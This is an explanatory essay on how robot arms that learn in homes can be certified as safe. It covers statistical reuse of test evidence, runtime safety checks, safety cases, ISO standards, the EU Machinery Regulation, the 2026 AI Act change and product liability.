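Strictly, the trials provide no evidence that the new policy is safe, because they tested the old one. If the carer corrects her robot arm once a week and each correction changes the policy, each version makes 21 deliveries at three cups a day. Even if all 21 succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 13%, and the next correction resets the count to zero.

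Engineers can reuse old evidence if they can show how little the behaviour has changed. If the old version fails in at most a share p of deliveries, and the new one moves differently in at most a share d, then the new one fails in at most p + d, because the two versions have the same outcome whenever they move identically.

Engineers can estimate d without running the robot by feeding recordings of old deliveries to the new policy and comparing the movements it proposes with the recorded ones. If 300 recordings show no difference, d is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the old version also made 300 deliveries without a failure, its failure rate is below 1% with the same confidence. The new version's failure rate is then below 2% with at least 90% confidence.

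Most updates are meant to change the robot's behavior in some cases, and those cases need new tests. Suppose the old version made 3,000 clean deliveries, which limits its failure rate to 0.1%. The new version behaves differently only when the laptop is beside the chair, which happens in 5% of deliveries. After 150 clean runs with the laptop there, the failure rate in that layout is at most 2%, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate and brings the limit to 0.2%. Without the old results, the engineers would have needed 1,500 clean runs to show the same limit.

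This saving depends on identifying where the two versions differ. A lesson that adjusts a large network can shift every movement slightly, and somebody then has to decide whether two extra degrees of tilt count as a difference. Recordings from a familiar kitchen also contain no unfamiliar scenes, the kind in which the model in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* got worse.

### Proposed answers

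In 2007 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed "just-in-time certification", which moves part of the analysis from design to operation. For an arm carrying a cup of tea, engineers might prove before sale that the arm can stop without spilling or hitting anyone if the load is under 500 g, the cup is moving slower than 25 cm a second and nobody is within 30 cm. The arm then checks those conditions throughout each movement. The certificate covers the proof and the checking software, so it doesn't depend on which policy proposed the movement. Eder and colleagues wanted something similar in 2014, because a hazard analysis done beforehand can't cover everything a user might later teach the robot.

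The approach works only if the conditions cover every hazard, the sensors measure those conditions correctly, and the arm always has a safe action available when a check fails. CORE and Safety Chip tested checks of this kind on real four-legged robots, but the experiments were far too small to support a certificate. Even if all 30 of CORE's trials had succeeded, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 10%.

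The simplest approach is to put a fixed safety layer around a changing policy. The manufacturer certifies the speed limit, the force limit and the filter, and the policy inside them can change every day. This approach has by far the longest record on real machines, since force-limited arms have worked beside people in factories for years. It assumes that the learning software cannot bypass or alter the layer, and that users never teach the arm to lift more than the braking calculation allows. Certifying an arm against collisions also doesn't cover other hazards, such as spilling hot tea on someone.

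Another option is to agree the limits of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and how they will assess its effects. They can then release those changes without a new application. A plan for the tea arm might allow new routes and new cups but not a higher speed, a steeper tilt or a shorter distance from a face. Limits on things a sensor can measure are easy to enforce, but a limit such as "new ways of handing over a cup" is much harder. The robot learning experiments in the earlier sections did not use such a plan.

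A manufacturer can also re-test every update. This suits Waymo, which releases new driving software fairly rarely, but AgiBot's robots received new policies too quickly for any physical test. A home robot arm could learn during the day, test the new version overnight in a simulation of its room, and keep the previous version if the new one fails.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a faulty version will eventually pass. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 runs. If the software produces a new version with that failure rate every night and installs the first one that passes, there is about a 75% chance that it will install one within three nights. The overnight test therefore has to be much longer than a one-time test, or use new scenes each time.

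A safety case organizes this evidence into a written argument. It breaks a claim, such as "this arm will not scald anyone in this home", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One might be that a full cup never tilts past 5 degrees, supported by measurements, and another that no lesson can change that limit, supported by a review of the software. When the policy changes, only the claims that depend on it need new evidence. The University of York published a method in 2021 for building such arguments about machine-learning components, and the American standard UL 4600 calls for a safety case for driverless vehicles. York's method was written for models that finish learning before release, so it is not enough for a robot that learns from its owner.

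A safety case can also reassure people who already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. An assessor of the tea arm should look hardest for hazards the safety case leaves out, such as the presence of a child.

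### The standards as they stand

A revised edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, appeared in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It incorporates TS 15066, the guidance on workspaces shared by people and robots that Eder and colleagues criticised in draft. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and classes of robot with their own test methods. The article lists no changes that address learning after installation.

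The carer's arm falls under a different standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots, and will include conditions for physical contact between robots and people. In June 2026 ISO listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, the last vote before publication.

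Humanoids fit badly into both standards, because a robot that has to balance may fall on somebody when its power is cut. A reader's comment under the article on ISO 10218 quotes a definition that would cover a humanoid's arms in a factory but not the hazards of its walking. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively to stay upright, but it will not cover how a humanoid should behave in a home.

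In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. That route is incomplete for robots that learn. In April 2026, at the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, the European Commission reported that experts were reviewing around 670 existing standards against the new machinery law. Participants worried that the standards only partly covered AI and cybersecurity.

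The Commission is also writing a non-binding guide to the law. By November it had released four chapters, on control systems and cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and power lines. In October, the drafting group had not yet fully agreed on the part about AI-based safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The law applies from 20 January 2027.

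### What EU law requires of machines that learn

That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and directly addresses machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Several of its requirements would matter to the carer.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the carer's arm |
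|---|---|
| The risk assessment covers hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution | Before sale, the manufacturer has to consider what people are likely to teach it |
| The machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space | No lesson can extend where the arm may go |
| The machine prevents changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including while it learns | The arm has to refuse a lesson that takes hot tea across someone's lap |
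| It is possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Somebody must be able to undo a bad lesson |
| Where relevant, the machine tells operators what it will do and why, in a way they can understand | The arm announces a new route to the carer |
| An emergency stop works as fast as possible without creating new risks | Stopping must not throw the tea |

These rules make the manufacturer responsible for keeping the arm safe even if the carer teaches it badly. However, the duty to explain has a gap because it covers only operators, which includes people who operate or adjust the machine. The person in the chair is only an "exposed person", so this rule does not require the arm to tell them anything.

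A "defined task" is easy to state for some machines. Heute's *Mähroboter* explains that a robot lawnmower that learns is not allowed to leave its work area, so it can't start mowing the pavement. The task is harder to define for a home arm whose selling point is that its owner can teach it tasks the manufacturer never thought of. A manufacturer might define the task as moving household objects under 2 kg within the arm's reach, which would meet the wording of the requirement but exclude almost nothing the arm could be taught.

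The Regulation also requires that a software-based safety system in a self-evolving machine be able to record data about its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years. These records would help an investigator find out why a filter did or didn't act. But the five-year log covers only versions of the safety software, so the learned policy that the robot was using during an accident may be gone days later. The records are kept only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, and these provisions give an injured person no right to see them.

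Independent assessment is compulsory only when the learning system itself performs a safety function. The European Union's legislators justify this rule in the law's recitals on the grounds that such systems are opaque and depend on data, which can make harm more likely and more severe. Software that cannot learn or evolve is exempt. If the manufacturer of the carer's arm relies for safety only on a fixed filter around the learning policy, the arm probably doesn't need independent assessment. If the manufacturer relies on the policy having learned to slow down near people, a notified body has to assess that part.

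This gives manufacturers a good reason to choose a fixed safety layer. It also means that no independent party has to check whether the layer covers the right harms.

The text never defines "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a filter that engineers trained on images and then froze before sale needs independent assessment. Such a filter has learned, but it no longer evolves. A manufacturer would look for an answer in the Commission's guide, but the relevant part is unfinished.

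### Does the Regulation cover a home robot?

The Regulation probably covers a humanoid or a general-purpose arm, but not every home robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. It does not define "household appliance", but the Commission's guide to the old directive said a similar exclusion applied to housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and not to garden machines. The Regulation therefore probably covers a robot mower but not a robot vacuum cleaner.

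The law firm SKW Schwarz says that humanoids generally count as machinery. That seems the better reading for a robot that fetches, lifts and opens doors, but a maker of an arm that only loads dishwashers could argue that the arm is a kitchen appliance. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, also notes that the Regulation excludes some robots that work closely with people. He sees it as setting a minimum level of safety on which later laws could build.

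An excluded consumer robot must still be safe under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. Assessors must consider a product's ability to learn, among other things, but the regulation has no detailed requirements like those in the table.

The Commission can add new categories to the list of machines that need stricter assessment, after reviewing accidents and "close calls". It may have little data on home robots, because its current accident study relies on workplace data. The EU's injury database would have added accidents elsewhere, but its structure did not fit.

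### The 2026 change and the alleged gap

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI that works as a safety component in a machine, in areas such as data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Machinery manufacturers would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

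In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves safeguards for AI in machinery unsettled for two years, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the unions point out that standards cannot create protections that the law lacks.

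The legislators reply that the requirements are moving, and that the deadline matches the date when the AI Act's rules for products take effect. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety rules, agrees that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, and adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The British government, which must apply the Machinery Regulation in Northern Ireland, expects few machines to count as high-risk at present, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

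The dates support the legislators on one point. The same 2026 law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products from August 2027 to August 2028, so workers would have waited the extra year anyway, and moving machinery to another law did not add to the delay.

The unions have a stronger case about content. The Commission has to "reflect" the AI Act's requirements, which leaves room to trim them, and the British memorandum expects "further streamlining". The unions overstate the gap when they say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since it limits what a machine may learn and requires records of safety decisions. But those rules are for self-evolving machines, so they may not cover a braking model that stopped learning in the factory. The forklift in the unions' example could well have such a model.

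The dispute matters less to the carer than it seems. The AI Act counts AI in a machine as high-risk only if the machine belongs to a category listed for stricter assessment. A robot arm with a learning policy and a fixed filter probably belongs to none of these categories, so the high-risk rules would not have applied to it under either law.

### When somebody gets hurt

Liability law applies after an accident, whether or not the robot had a certificate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) explains that the directive helps injured people by letting a court presume a product was defective if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A court can also presume a defect if the case is so technical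 that proof would be excessively difficult, as it would be in most disputes about a neural network.

Under the Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect did not exist when they sold the product, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control. A court would have to decide whether a lesson that the carer taught the arm, without any contact with the company, is within the manufacturer's control.

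If a robot arm is defective and a carer has also taught it badly, the carer's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a person the arm scalds. The manufacturer must also compensate the owner of a laptop the arm damages, unless the owner uses the laptop only for work.

This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to limit what their robots can learn. It protects the seated person less than a tilt limit would, because compensation comes only after the person has been burned.

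### The United States and China

The United States has no general requirement that home robots be approved before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous product, and companies must report serious hazards they discover. Workplace regulators rely on general duties and industry standards, including the American version of ISO 10218. The Food and Drug Administration does review many medical robots before sale, but an American family could still buy a learning robot arm that no authority has examined, and rely on the courts if it hurts somebody.

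China has relied mainly on national standards, many of them voluntary. In 2018 it adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a recommended standard. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards, with a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework lists the standards that experts still have to write. Chinese makers that export to Europe must also meet the EU's rules, so a humanoid they sell in Germany from 20 January 2027 will face legal limits on what it may learn.
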